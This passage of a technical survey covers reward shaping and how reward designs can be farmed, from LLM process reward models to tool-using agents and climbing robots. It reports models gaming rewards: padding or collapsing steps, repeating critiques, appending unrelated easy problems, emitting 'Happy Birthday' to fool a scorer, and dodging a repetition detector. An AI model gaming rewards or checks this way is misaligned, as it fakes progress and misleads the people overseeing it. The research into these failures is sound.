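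The second repair, Delta, rewards step k with the difference p_k − p_(k+1). The next-to-last step earns its whole score, and the last step earns 0 because the check of the final answer already covers it. The rewards add up to

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (p_(K−2) − p_(K−1)) + p_(K−1) = p₁

If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which total 0.9. Inserting fifty copies of the second step does not change the total.

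The formula resembles potential-based shaping without discounting, with Φ = −p and a potential of 0 at the end, but Delta assigns each difference one step too early. The score changes from p_k to p_(k+1) when the model writes step k + 1, but Delta includes the difference in the reward for step k. True shaping would include it in the reward for step k + 1 and would also subtract p₁ from the reward for the first step, so the total would be the same for every solution to a given problem. Under Delta, the total is p₁, which depends on how the model begins, so Delta does not have policy invariance even though its rewards telescope.

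The misplacement also changes what the model learns from each step. Gao and colleagues prove that the rewards from step k onwards add up to p_k, the score of step k, plus the reward for the final answer. The training method reinforces each step according to this total. Later steps' scores don't affect it, which removes the incentive to add more steps. A model may still prefer an easy step with a high score to a harder step that would advance the solution, unless the easy step leads to a wrong answer.

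| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH (percent) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9 |
| Final answer | 30.6 |
| Final answer and step scores, after one pass | 11.2 |
| Final answer and Clip | 30.3 |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.7 |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Combining Clip and Delta beat the final-answer reward for five of the six models tested on MATH, always by less than one percentage point.

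### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the lowest score in the solution:

min(p₁, p₂, …, p_K)

People who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Adding a step can't raise that minimum, so a model can't improve a solution's rating by repeating steps.

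In practice, the researchers used a smooth approximation. They multiplied each score p by a weight proportional to e^(−p/T), with T = 0.1 and the weights adding up to 1. The lowest scores get most of the weight, but the total is still an average, so repeating an above-average step raises it. For example, a solution with one step at 0.6 and one at 0.8 gets about 0.62. With ten copies of the better step, it gets about 0.72. This leaves a small incentive for padding, although the total can never exceed the best single score.

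With the sum, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. With the minimum, the model reached 49.3 percent without any checks of its final answers. A model trained only on such checks reached 48.3 percent and needed about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

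However, the minimum led to another failure around step 270, when the reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores a polite phrase highly without any information about whether a solution follows. The minimum probably encouraged such replies, because further steps could lower the score but not raise it. The model earns the reward once and stops, so this is an error in the reward model rather than a loop. When the researchers also checked the final answers for a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the average accuracy rose to 53.3 percent.

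The same study trained another model with the minimum and some checked answers, but doubled the weight of the process reward. This model came to repeat itself even though repeating a step did not raise the reward. For the first 360 training steps, none of its solutions with correct answers was highly repetitive. At step 361, a few were, and by step 365 the training had collapsed. The repetitive solutions passed the answer check because their final answers were right, and training then reinforced all their text, including the repetition. Giving such solutions a reward of 0 did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

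### Step inflation and step reduction

A reward with a fixed maximum can still encourage extra steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues trained process reward models that write out a judgment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. One of the rewards they built from these judgments was

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the verdict is favorable, otherwise 0)

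This can never exceed 1. But the model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80, but used 39 steps for the same problem at training step 270, spreading basic additions over several lines.

Extra correct steps raise the reward by lowering the share of steps that are wrong. If one step in 19 is wrong, 94.7 percent of the steps are correct. Adding 20 correct steps raises that to 97.4 percent and adds 0.011 to the reward. The model can repeat this in a loop by writing more trivial steps, but each one adds less than the one before. Even a small gain can matter because the training method, GRPO, compares a solution only with other attempts at the same problem. When the verdicts on those attempts agree, the share of correct steps determines which of them training reinforces. Of the four rewards in the study, this one led to the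 lowest accuracy.

Another method in the study reinforced only the correct steps of successful solutions and discouraged only the incorrect steps of failed ones. Solutions still kept getting longer under this reward when there was no penalty for extra steps. Rahman and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model's failure to find most of the errors in long solutions. The extra length therefore made the scores less accurate, apart from any reward gained by repeating steps.

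A third reward had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step 1/K in a solution with K steps, and models trained on it put their entire solution into a single step. A fully correct solution earns a total of 1 however many steps it has, but training favored solutions with fewer steps because of how it compared them. It subtracted the average reward of all steps in all attempts at a problem from each step's reward, then added up the results for each attempt. Suppose one attempt has a single correct step and another has ten. The first earns 1 for its step and the second earns 0.1 for each, so the average over the eleven steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. After the subtraction, the one-step attempt gets about 0.82 and the first step of the other gets 10 × (0.1 − 2/11), or about −0.82. Training thus reinforces one solution and discourages an equally good one because the model divided it into more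 steps.

Cheng and colleagues found the same behavior when they compared solutions by average reward per step. Their model ended up writing everything as one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Neither case is a loop, because the model gains by avoiding steps and cannot gain more by doing it again.

### Errors that look like farming

Some failures produce long or repetitive answers even though the reward does not accumulate. When Rahman and colleagues used only the reward model's verdict as the reward and did not enforce a format, the model attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model scored the appended problem as correct. One appended problem earned the full reward, so a second would have added nothing. With two of the three reward models, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, and accuracy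 on the test problems fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with no text after it, stopped this exploit.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers and write critiques of them. Part of the reward, called the process reward, depended on how well the model's critiques matched a human's. They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. An extra critique can raise recall but never lower it, so the model wrote far too many critiques. They then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's critiques that match a human point. After long training, the model began to repeat the same critique. The process reward rose, while the model chose the better answer less often.

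Repetition could not have earned a growing total here, because each set of critiques only passed or failed, and it passed if its F1 score was above 0.5. One possible explanation is that the program that compared the critiques counted copies as separate matches. Suppose the human makes two points, and the model writes three critiques, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so the F1 score is 0.40 and the model fails. If it writes the matching critique four times, four of its six critiques match. Precision rises to 2/3, the F1 score to 0.57, and the model passes. Wang and colleagues changed the comparison program's instructions so that it first checks for repeated arguments. They describe these failures but give no measurements.

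### An agent that keeps gathering evidence

Agents that use tools can loop by repeating actions that made sense the first time. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers by choosing, ordering and trimming shots and adding sound and transitions. One AI model scored the finished edit. Another scored each turn, and the agent received these scores as an additional reward.

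| Reward in training | Overall score | Turns per run | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.284 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Finished edit only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores with a fixed weight | 0.334 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores with a weight that falls to 0 | 0.447 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight on the turn scores, the agent looked at more images, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often. But it kept calling tools to gather evidence, and in 44.1 percent of runs it reached a limit before finishing. Late in training, the turn scores continued to rise while the scores for finished edits fell.

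Unlike the step scores in the mathematics experiments, these turn scores did not add up over a run. Training compared each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, so the average bonus at any turn was 0 and a longer run had no built-in advantage. The agent more likely looped because the judge considered one turn at a time. At turn 30, inspecting another shot may well look more useful than handing in an imperfect edit. If the same is true at every later turn, the agent never learns to finish. This behavior still fits the definition of a loop, because the agent kept returning to a situation in which one more look scored well.

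Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight of the turn scores to 0 between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The agent kept most of its habit of inspecting images but finished far more often, and its overall score was the highest. Most of the gain over training on finished edits alone came from the longest task, adding sound and transitions, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. Even the fixed weight raised the score on that task, to 0.239. Turn scores were therefore useful early in training, before the agent had learned to exploit them.

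### Rewarding changes in progress

Designers may want an agent to check and revise its work, but rewarding these actions directly encourages the agent to repeat them. If each check earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, eleven unnecessary checks earn more than a correct answer. HarnessMDP (July 2026), a potential-based design for agents, shows that direct rewards for checking or revising favor needless steps.

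A potential can reward the effect of a check instead. Let the potential Φ be the probability that the agent's current draft is correct, and suppose it is 0.6. A perfect check raises Φ to 1 if the draft is correct and lowers it to 0 if not. Without discounting, the average reward for the check is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. A second check changes nothing and earns 0. If the first check finds an error, repairing it raises Φ again and earns a reward, so checking increases the average reward only through the repairs it makes possible.

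The reward that Zhang and colleagues propose in place of ordinary step scores, called conditional reward modeling, is also based on a potential. Their model estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the first to go irreparably wrong, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the solution is still on course after t steps is

S_t = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_t)

The potential is the logarithm of S_t, and there is no discounting. The reward for step t is therefore log S_t − log S_(t−1), which equals log(1 − h_t) and is never positive. Repeating a safe step barely lowers the total reward, but no loop of steps can raise it.

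The rewards for a whole solution add up to log S_T, the logarithm of the estimated probability that the final answer is correct. The policy invariance theorem, which Zhang and colleagues use to justify their reward, does not apply to it. Their task reward is 0 everywhere, so the objective is the potential left at the end, as in the reward that Chen and colleagues built for visual agents.

Training with this reward, without checking any final answers, produced 77.8 percent accuracy on 500 problems from MATH. Training on checked answers gave 76.2 percent, and the ordinary process reward model gave 71.6. Repetition stayed low throughout. The researchers also tried rewarding each step with 1 − h_t, without the logarithm. Solutions became much shorter and accuracy was only 71.4 percent, even though 1 − h_t is positive and would be expected to encourage padding. The sign of the step rewards therefore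 does not fully predict what a model will learn. The way training compares attempts can matter as much, as with the one-step solutions.

Keeping the final potential matters in practice because some training methods, including the basic form of GRPO, use only the total reward for each attempt. If the designer sets the final potential to 0, shaping adds the same constant to every attempt at a problem. That constant cancels out when training compares the attempts, so the shaping has no effect. If the final potential remains, it distinguishes a nearly complete attempt from one that made little progress, even when both fail the task.

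Tev, a design from October 2026, makes this choice deliberately. It rewards changes in a progress score but keeps the final score, and so changes the objective. For a reward of this general type, with a task reward R and a weight w on the changes in progress, the undiscounted total is

R + w[Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)]

The changes telescope, so extra steps and detours earn nothing.

However, the kept score can make an agent settle for partial success. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and progress, measured from 0 to 1, earns an additional reward with weight w. A bold plan succeeds 30 percent of the time and otherwise makes no progress, while a cautious plan always reaches 0.9 but never succeeds. The average reward is 0.3(1 + w) for the bold plan and 0.9w for the cautious one. If w is above 0.5, the agent earns more on average from the cautious plan, even though that plan never completes the task.

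## Rewards that pay for each piece of progress only once

Potential-based rewards keep loops from earning anything by penalizing every step back. A designer can instead leave steps back unpenalized and reward each piece of progress only once. The simplest version uses a high-water mark, rewarding the agent only when its progress exceeds its previous best in the episode.

### The high-water mark

Let p_t be the agent's progress after step t, and let M_t be the highest progress up to that point. The reward for the next step is

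M_(t+1) − M_t = max(0, p_(t+1) − M_t)

Suppose progress goes from 0 to 0.3, back to 0.1, up to 0.3 again and then to 0.5. The agent earns 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.2, for a total of 0.5. If it were rewarded for every advance and not penalized for setbacks, it would earn 0.7, because returning from 0.1 to 0.3 would add another 0.2.

The high-water mark M depends on the agent's history, so the ordinary state does not determine it. If M is added to the state, the reward is the change in the potential Φ(s, M) = M between successive states. Without discounting, the rewards sum to M_T − M_0, so an agent can never collect more than the range of progress.

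Loops stay unprofitable when rewards are discounted. The record never falls, so if an agent returns to the same state with the same record, it never raised the record along the way, and every step of the loop earned 0. At γ = 0.99, shuttling forever was worth 50.25 under the delivery robot's original reward. With a high-water mark, it is worth 1, earned on the first trip to Middle, while delivering the parcel is still worth 5.95.

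In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used this reward to train agents on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. Their benchmark scores a player by horizontal distance from the start, so moving left loses points. But in one level the player has to go left for a long way before going right again, which takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds. Nichol and colleagues rewarded only increases in the maximum horizontal position, so agents lost no reward by backtracking, and they report a "sizable performance boost". They also point out that this reward gives no information about when to go back. At about 15 steps per second, the detour lasts 300 to 450 steps without any reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward after the detour is discounted to 1 to 5 percent of its value.

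A high-water mark can also carry over from one round of training to the next. In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews each of its attempts at a task and estimates what fraction of the subtasks it completed. It earns the amount by which this estimate exceeds the mark, which is the best average success rate of any earlier group of attempts at that task. Only complete successes raise the mark, so a model that always finds the right product in an online shop but never buys it keeps the mark at 0 and can earn the same partial reward in every round. Comparing each estimate with the best earlier estimate would prevent this, but a single overestimate would then raise the mark permanently.

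### A robot at the edge of a platform

In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 meters high, about 114 percent of its leg length. Their "ratchet" reward is 0 on steps where the robot beats its best progress so far and −1 on all others. For the climb, they applied it separately to the height of the lower body and the forward position of the center of mass. They compared it with six other task rewards.

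| Task reward | What it rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Matching a commanded forward speed | Got stuck at the edge |
| RND | Reaching unfamiliar states, plus success | Did not learn the climb |
| Distance | Being close to the target | Failed to combine success with safe contact forces |
| Distance, with contact penalties cut to a tenth | Being close to the target | Jumped onto the platform with hard impacts |
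| Direction | Moving towards the target | Went back and forth at the edge |
| Increment | Any gain in height or forward position since the last step | Went back and forth at the edge |
| Ratchet | Beating the best progress so far | Climbed in 98.8 percent of 1,000 simulated trials |

With the ratchet reward, the real robot also succeeded in 44 of 45 climbs, at three platform heights and various approach angles.

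The looping robots retreated abruptly and then advanced slowly because the reward formulas favored this pattern. Increment gives a fixed reward for every step on which the robot advances, however little, and subtracts nothing for a retreat. A robot that jumps back in 2 steps and creeps forward for 20 therefore earns the reward on 20 of 22 steps. Direction does penalize retreat, since its reward is the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the target, which is 1 for moving straight towards the target and −1 for moving straight away. But the cosine ignores speed, so the same loop earns 20 − 2 = 18 before weighting. A penalty for retreat prevents loops only if it is proportional to the ground lost, rather than to the time the robot takes to lose it.

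Neither of these rewards was a true potential difference. The experiment therefore shows that the ratchet works better than two rewards an agent can farm by going in circles, but not that it works better than potential-based shaping.

The ratchet also differs from the high-water mark because the size of an improvement does not matter. A robot that moves forward a millimeter per step avoids the penalty, as does one that climbs quickly. Wang and colleagues wanted this property because rewards for fast progress had led to jumping. On the real platform, the robot's torso paused at the edge while the robot placed its leading leg. Total reward is no longer tied to total progress, but the robot still cannot gain reward by looping because no step earns a positive reward, as with the Clip repair for step scores. To give the robot a reason to finish, the penalties stop once it reaches the goal, and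 a reward for good posture in the last second goes only to robots that have reached it.

### Milestones and limits on progress

Milestones are a coarser version of the high-water mark. The agent earns a bonus the first time it picks up a key or opens a door, and nothing for doing so again. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a repeatable bonus in a grid world where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward function that gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5 percent of the time.

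A designer can also limit how far an agent retreats. Izawa, Takai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains*, trained a simulated robot to drive to targets in a lava tube. Imaginary rings surround each target at intervals of 10 centimeters, and the robot earns a reward only the first time it crosses each one. The episode ends in failure if the robot drifts more than about 20 centimeters back from the innermost ring it has reached.

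Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, used the steps of a successful attempt at a task as milestones for a language model's failed attempts at the same task. A step similar to a milestone earned credit only if that milestone came later than any that had already earned credit. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate was 93.7 percent with this rule and 90.1 percent when repeated matches could earn credit again. That difference is within the variation between the three training runs of each version. On tasks with two objects to put away, the success rate was 90.9 percent with the rule and 77.8 percent without it.

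Another way to limit repetition is to stop counting progress above some level. Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fiatlux*, a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid has to position a ladder, climb it, replace a light bulb and dispose of the old one. They measure the removal of the old bulb by its distance from the socket. Without a limit, the robot could keep earning reward by carrying the bulb farther away, so progress stops counting at 10 centimeters. A perfect run scores 55 points, with 30 from the four progress rewards and 25 from one-time bonuses for completing parts of the task. If the robot received the bonus for installing the new bulb at every step, it could keep earning reward by waiting, because the bulb stays in its socket.

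### Bonuses that fade

If a designer doesn't know the useful milestones in advance, the agent can earn a bonus for visiting any state, with the bonus shrinking at each return. How fast it shrinks determines whether the total bonus from a state is limited. If a bonus of 1 halves with every visit, the agent can never collect more than 2 from that state. If the nth visit earns 1/√n, 100 visits earn about 18.6, and the total grows without limit.

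Random Network Distillation (RND) gives a similar bonus in environments with too many states to count. It trains one neural network to predict the output of another, fixed network, and the bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks as the first network learns. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* found that the size of this bonus was hard to choose. On a small version of the key-and-door task, agents with a bonus weight of 0.01 succeeded in all of the final episodes, while those with a weight of 0.1 succeeded in 14.8 percent. On a larger version, none of the three weights tested raised the success rate above 1 percent.

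A bonus for prediction error may also persist if the agent finds a source of noise, such as a television showing static, because the agent can't learn to predict the next image. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding learning progress instead, so the agent earns a bonus when its predictions improve. Its predictions of static soon stop improving, so watching static stops earning reward. In the paper's experiments, this bonus led to more efficient exploration than bonuses for prediction error.

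### A cost for every step

A penalty on every step discourages repetition without changing the bonus. Without discounting, a loop of L steps that gains g before the penalty reduces the agent's total reward once the penalty per step, c, exceeds the average gain per step, g/L.

A penalty at each step can help an agent learn as well as discourage loops. In one version of the Mountain Car task, the agent receives a reward of -1 at every step, and the episode ends only when the car reaches the goal or runs out of time. According to *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), this penalty gives the agent a learning signal on every transition, so exploration is no longer the main difficulty.

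An agent that can end the episode in another way may prefer to quit. Suppose the best route to the goal takes n steps and earns R before costs, while a crash ends the episode after one step and earns nothing. The agent does better by crashing if

R − cn < −c, or c > R/(n − 1)

With a reward of R = 5 for finishing in n = 20 steps, any per-step penalty above about 0.26 makes crashing on the first step better than finishing. At a penalty of 0.6, for example, finishing earns −7 and crashing earns −0.6. Discouraging a loop that averages 0.5 per step requires a penalty above 0.5, so no penalty prevents both looping and quitting unless the designer raises R above 9.5 or also penalizes the crash. Wang and colleagues gave their robot 15 points for each step without a fall and deducted 800 if it ended an episode early, while the ratchet deducts at most 8 per step during the climb.

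A penalty too small to make the agent quit may also be too small to guide it. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) trained agents to navigate buildings with a reward of 2.5 for success, a penalty of 0.0001 per step and a reward equal to the reduction in distance to the goal. An agent that moved away from the goal lost as much distance reward as it gained by moving back. When the researchers removed the distance reward, the agent failed completely.

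Some designers still combine a one-sided bonus with a penalty. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (November 2026), a robot arm learning to avoid obstacles loses reward at each step equal to its distance from the goal and earns λ times any reduction in that distance. Moving away carries no extra penalty, so that the arm can take detours. If the arm backs away by a small distance a and then returns, it gains λa from the bonus and loses a compared with standing still. Rocking back and forth is therefore better than standing still whenever λ is above 1, though reaching the goal may be better than either. A high-water mark would permit the same detours without creating this loop.

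### Lost progress

When each piece of progress is rewarded only once, the agent can retreat without losing reward, which is also the method's main weakness. Bushuyeu and colleagues use a high-water mark for height in a separate ladder-climbing task but reject it for the bulb task because, they argue, a robot could carry the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it there and keep nearly all the reward. They instead reward the change in progress at each step, so the robot loses reward when its progress decreases.

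The example of the dropped bulb is less convincing than the principle. Progress is measured by the bulb's distance from the crate, so a bulb that lands beside the crate keeps most of its progress under either reward. A separate penalty deters the robot from dropping a bulb, and a drop also ends the episode. The ladder is a better example. If the robot puts it under the light and then pushes it away again, it loses the points under a reward for changes in distance but keeps them under a high-water mark.

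In the climbing task, a separate penalty only partly discourages falls. A meter of new height earns 500 points before scaling, and a fall subtracts 200. Ignoring the smaller terms, a robot that climbs a meter and falls off still ends up 300 points ahead of one that stayed on the floor. Bushuyeu and colleagues scored no baselines trained on these rewards, so it is unclear whether a trained robot would become reckless.

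A high-water mark also gives an agent no reward for regaining lost progress. An agent that reaches 0.9 and slips back to 0.2 earns nothing until it passes 0.9 again, although it may need guidance most while recovering. *Event2Reward* (2026) instead uses potential-based shaping for robots, with a learned estimate of progress that is meant to fall when the robot undoes earlier work.

### Memory and the best policy

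Under a high-water mark, a move earns a reward only if it beats the agent's record, so the same move from the same position can earn a reward one time and nothing the next. An agent without access to that record cannot predict whether it will be rewarded. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the record to the critic, the network that estimates future rewards during training, but not to the network that controls the robot.

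Potential-based shaping avoids this problem only if the current state alone is enough to determine progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, give the example of a robot that must pick up and place several objects. Its first and second pickups can look nearly identical, even though the robot is further along at the second. They recommend that progress models track which subgoals the robot has completed and which it has since undone.

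Even with perfect memory, a one-time bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot earns 5 for delivering the parcel and a one-time bonus of 1 for visiting a side room, which adds two steps to its trip. At γ = 0.95, going straight to the goal is worth 4.75. Visiting the side room first is worth 1 + 0.95³ × 5, or 5.29, so the robot makes the detour. It visits the room only once, which limits the harm, but it delivers the parcel two steps late.

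*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained agents to find destinations by moving between panoramic street images. Within 200 meters of the goal, each location gave a bonus that was larger the closer it was. To stop agents from harvesting these bonuses around the goal, the researchers gave each one only once, and only if the agent was getting closer. They acknowledge that a longer route could still earn slightly more. For example, a route with locations 175, 150 and 125 meters from the goal earns bonuses of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 times the goal reward, or 1.5 in total, while a winding route with locations at 180, 160, 140 and 120 meters earns 2.0.

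### Waiting for a lucky reading

The high-water mark can also reward a robot for doing nothing if the measure of progress is noisy. Suppose a robot stands still, and each reading of its progress equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. Eventually, a reading will set a new record by chance. The expected maximum of 100 such readings is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 percent of the task, standing still for 100 readings earns the robot, on average, about as much reward as completing 5 percent of the work.

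The gain from waiting grows slowly, reaching only about 3.2 standard deviations after 1,000 readings. But because the record is inflated, the robot now has to advance by roughly 5 percent of the task before an average reading earns any reward, and a single false reading of 100 percent would end its rewards for the rest of the episode.

The same noise affects other rewards differently. A one-sided bonus for every increase earns about 0.56 standard deviations per step, or about 56 over 100 readings, so it is far easier to exploit. Plain differences add up to the last reading minus the first, which averages 0 if the robot cannot choose when the episode ends. The ratchet reward depends on how often the robot sets a record, and a motionless robot would set about four new records on average in 100 readings, so it would still incur the penalty on nearly every step.

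A designer can reduce the problem by averaging several readings or by requiring each new record to beat the old one by a margin larger than the measurement errors. With such a margin, however, the agent gets no reward for small but real gains.

### Four tests

The table compares these designs with potential-based shaping. It assumes accurate measures of progress.

| Reward | Does a lap pay? | Does retreat cost reward? | Are the optimal policies preserved? | Does it need memory? |
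|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0 at the end | Gives looping no advantage | Yes | Yes | Only if progress depends on history |
| High-water mark | Only while it sets new records | No | Not in general | Yes, the record |
| Ratchet | Never | Yes, but no more than standing still | Not in general | Yes, the record |
| One-time milestones | Only the first time | No | Not in general | Yes, the milestones reached |
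| Saturating progress differences | Not without discounting | Yes, below the limit | Not in general | Only if progress depends on history |
| Fading bonuses | Less each time | No | Not while the bonus lasts | Yes, a count or a trained network |
| Cost per step | Only if the loop's average gain exceeds the cost | Only through lost time | Not if episodes can differ in length | No |

High-water-mark and milestone rewards, the alternatives to potential-based shaping, are best suited to tasks that require long detours, because they don't penalize the agent for making them. They are least suitable when the agent can undo something valuable, unless the designer penalizes that loss separately.

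Using the high-water mark as the potential in the full formula can also preserve the optimal policies. The bonus is γM′ − M, where M is the record before the step and M′ is the record after it, and the potential is 0 at the end of the episode. The discounted total is always −M_0, so neither an extra milestone nor a lucky reading can raise it. Retreating is penalized no more than standing still, but the agent must carry the record in memory and loses (1 − γ)M on every step that does not set a new record.

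## When the potential is learned, revised or manipulated

Designers rarely know a good potential in advance. They may learn it from video, revise it while the agent trains, or make it depend on what the agent does. Shaping with a bounded potential preserves the optimal policies under these conditions:

- The potential does not depend on the action the agent is about to choose.
- The potential stays fixed, or the same value counts when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves.
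- The potential is 0 wherever an episode ends.

Preserving the optimal policies helps the designer only if the task reward is sound, meaning its optimal policies are the ones the designer wants. The potential doesn't have to be accurate. But an agent that can raise the potential without making real progress may gain from doing so if the task reward is unsound or one of the conditions fails.

### A task reward that already favors a loop

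Shaping preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is bad, so it would have left the racing boat circling in its lagoon. The same risk exists when a program has to detect success. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a drawer. The task reward was 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position, and some episodes lasted 500 steps. The designer wants the robot to keep the object there, but if the detector mistook a half-open drawer for an open one, the robot could stop halfway and collect the reward hundreds of times, whatever potential was used.

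### A potential that changes between two moves

Suppose the delivery robot trains without discounting, and Φ(Start) is always 0. When the robot arrives at Middle, Φ(Middle) is 1, so it earns a bonus of 1. The designer then retrains the potential, and Φ(Middle) falls to 0.4. When the robot goes back to Start, it loses only 0.4. It has earned 0.6 from the round trip, although it would have earned 0 if either the old potential or the new one had been used throughout.

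The 0.6 is the amount by which Φ(Middle) fell while the robot was there. The designer could subtract it at the moment of the revision. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, get the same total by dating each potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. Middle's potential was 1 when the robot arrived, so the robot loses 1 when it leaves, even if that potential has since changed.

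| Rule | Arriving at Middle | Revision | Returning to Start | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the latest potential at each move | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Subtract the revision separately | 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Use the potential from the time of arrival | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With time-stamped potentials, the bonuses telescope as they do when the potential is fixed. From state s at time t onwards, they add up to −Φ(s, t), whichever action the agent chooses next. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the agent's policy can settle even if the potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had believed, and demonstrated this with random potentials that kept changing. They also proved that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to setting the initial values in the agent's table, because initial values cannot include later revisions.

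A dealer who changes quotes between two trades can lose money in the same way. Suppose the dealer buys an item from a customer for 1, lowers the price to 0.4 and sells the item back. The customer has made 0.6, even though there was only one price at any moment and so neither set of quotes allowed arbitrage. The dated rule is like a policy of selling every item back at the price the dealer paid for it. A real dealer would lose money on such a policy when prices rose, because customers could choose whether to use it. The robot has no such choice, because it cannot leave Middle without giving up the 1.

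A single revision gives the robot only 0.6 in extra reward, and an upward revision would reduce its reward. The danger is greater when the agent's own behavior causes the revisions. Suppose a designer uses a state's novelty as its potential. Novelty falls while the agent is in the state, so under the undated rule the agent gains reward by arriving while the state is new and leaving once it is familiar.

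Storing experience creates another difficulty. Many training methods store old transitions in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. If the buffer holds the robot's trip to Middle from before the revision and a trip back from after it, the agent may estimate that a lap is worth 0.6. Because the agent can reuse these samples many times, a one-time gain can look like a gain the agent can repeat every lap. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by recalculating the bonus for every stored transition after each revision, so that they all use the same potential. Bahrpeyma names replay buffers, learned value estimates and reward rescaling as parts of modern systems in which the guarantee needs further conditions. Researchers don't yet know how fast a potential can change before learning becomes unstable.

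### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice is often about actions rather than states, such as pushing a cart in the direction in which the pole on top of it is leaning. In 2003, Wiewiora and two colleagues extended shaping to potentials of the form Φ(s, a), where a is the action. The bonus is

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The bonuses still telescope, but the total is now −Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another and can change the agent's choice.

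Suppose the delivery robot is at Middle, with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 5 for delivery. Delivering at once is worth 5, and returning to Start first is worth 0.95² × 5, or 4.51. Let Φ be −1 for going back from Middle and 0 for everything else. Going back is now worth 5.51, so the robot prefers it. But a robot that goes back on every visit never delivers the parcel and collects only 1 in total, which makes delivery look better again, so its preferred action never settles. Adding Φ(s, a) back to each value before comparing the actions fixes this by restoring the original 5 and 4.51.

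Action-dependent potentials are also hard to specify. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action and sets that action's potential to 1 and all others to 0. Without discounting, the bonus for taking that action is 0 − 1 = −1, so the advice discourages it.

They proposed that the expert simply state a reward for each action, R†(s, a), and let a program find the potential. While the agent learns its task, a second learner estimates Φ(s, a) as the return the agent would get if its only reward were −R†. Once this estimate is accurate, it satisfies

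Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ × (average of Φ(s′, a′))

Rearranging shows that the average bonus equals R†(s, a). Any advice, it seemed, could become a potential-based bonus that preserved the optimal policies.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. An agent given the advice as a plain reward found a loop, and its performance got worse with training. When the advice was converted into a potential, the agent learned faster than one with no advice.

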